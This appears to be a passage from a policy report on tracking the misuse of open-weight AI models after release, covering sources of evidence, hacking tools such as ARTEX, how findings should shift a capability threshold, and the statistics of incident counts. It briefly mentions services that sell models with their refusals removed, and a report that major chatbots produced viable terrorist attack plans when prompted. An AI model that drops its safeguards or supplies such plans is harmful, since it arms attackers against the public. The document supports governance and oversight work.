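| What to record | Who can observe it | What they are likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks, damage and the model used | Victims, investigators and police | Unnoticed attacks, and cases with no trace of the model |
| Requests to hosted copies of open models | Companies that run the models for customers | Use on private machines |
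| Attack software visible on the internet | Security companies that scan for it | Hidden copies, and the purpose of visible ones |
| Suspicious orders for DNA | DNA suppliers | Orders to suppliers that do not screen |
| Use by armed groups | Intelligence agencies and researchers | Use that members keep secret |
| Defensive work and other benefits | Users and researchers | Ordinary uses that nobody reports |

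Companies that host open-weight models are a neglected source of evidence about misuse. The NCSC reached its unrestricted GLM-5.3 through an outside provider, which could in principle have kept a record of how it was used. The podcast notes for *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) list two services that sell access to models with their refusals removed. A government could require hosting companies to report signs of serious crime without restricting downloads. Determined attackers would then have more reason to run their own copies, and legitimate users would lose some privacy to monitoring.

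Victims can look for patterns in their own logs. In the South Korean breaches, the traffic came from dozens of addresses in several countries, and no single request looked abnormal. Investigators could see the attack only by combining weak signs, such as one session accessing an unusually large number of records and similar queries arriving from changing addresses. Finding ARTEX in such traffic does not identify the model behind it, so investigators should record "model unknown" when they lack better evidence.

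Counts of tools need similar care. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable copies of PentAGI, another AI tool for testing security, but some of their owners may be testing systems with permission. When a developer withdraws a tool, that is also weak evidence that people have stopped using it. ARTEX's developer made the project closed source on 8 October, after people had copied it more than 12,000 times. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remained in use.

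Some misuse may stay hidden for years. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram in 2025 and early 2026. They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier. The lack of public cases before her interviews was therefore poor evidence that the group was not using AI.

Officials should track the benefits of open models as carefully as the harms, including investigations completed and flaws fixed. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* praises an open model's role in the response to the Hugging Face break-in. If officials record every attack involving open weights but only a few of the cases where open weights helped, their figures will make restriction look better than it is. They should also ask whether a closed model would have worked as well in those cases.

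### When the findings should move the threshold

What happens after release should influence whether a decision-maker raises the capability threshold, so that only more capable models face restrictions, or lowers it to include weaker ones.

| Finding | Effect on the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers do serious harm with a model below the threshold, and older models cannot repeat the attack | Lower it |
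| Older open models can repeat the attack equally well | Leave it, since restricting similar models would prevent little |
| A new tool makes already published models much more dangerous | Lower it for future models, and strengthen other defences |
| Expected incidents fail to appear, although investigators usually identify the model | Raise it |
| Defenders start installing fixes much faster | Raise it for hacking |
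| A year or two passes without a catastrophe | Leave it |

Estimating marginal risk requires a comparison with older models. The NCSC tested one version of ARTEX with one model on two targets, so its result cannot show what GLM-5.3 added. Repeating the GitLab test with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek v4.1-flash would cost little. If all three models succeeded at similar cost, the test would suggest that ARTEX mattered more than the choice of model. A threshold based only on a model's skill at building exploits would then miss much of the danger.

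Counting incidents before and after a release is a weaker method, because random variation can hide a real change. Suppose serious intrusions rise from 100 in the month before a release to 120 in the month after. If incidents are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 15, so the increase of 20 could easily be chance. A rise from 600 in the six months before to 720 in the six months after is much less likely to be chance, since the standard error is only about 36. It would still not prove that the release caused the rise, because new closed models and attack tools also appear during those months.

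A catastrophe would be much more informative than a year without one. Suppose a decision-maker is unsure whether catastrophes happen about once every ten years or once every hundred. A year without a catastrophe lowers the odds that the higher rate is correct by about 9%, while a single catastrophe in that year multiplies those odds by about nine.

This applies only if investigators can link the catastrophe to the release. In November, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them, so an attacker who used AI did not necessarily use an open-weight model. Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, including restrictions on distributing models. Governments can reduce that risk by deciding beforehand what evidence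 about the model they would need, and by making any emergency restriction expire unless investigators find that evidence.
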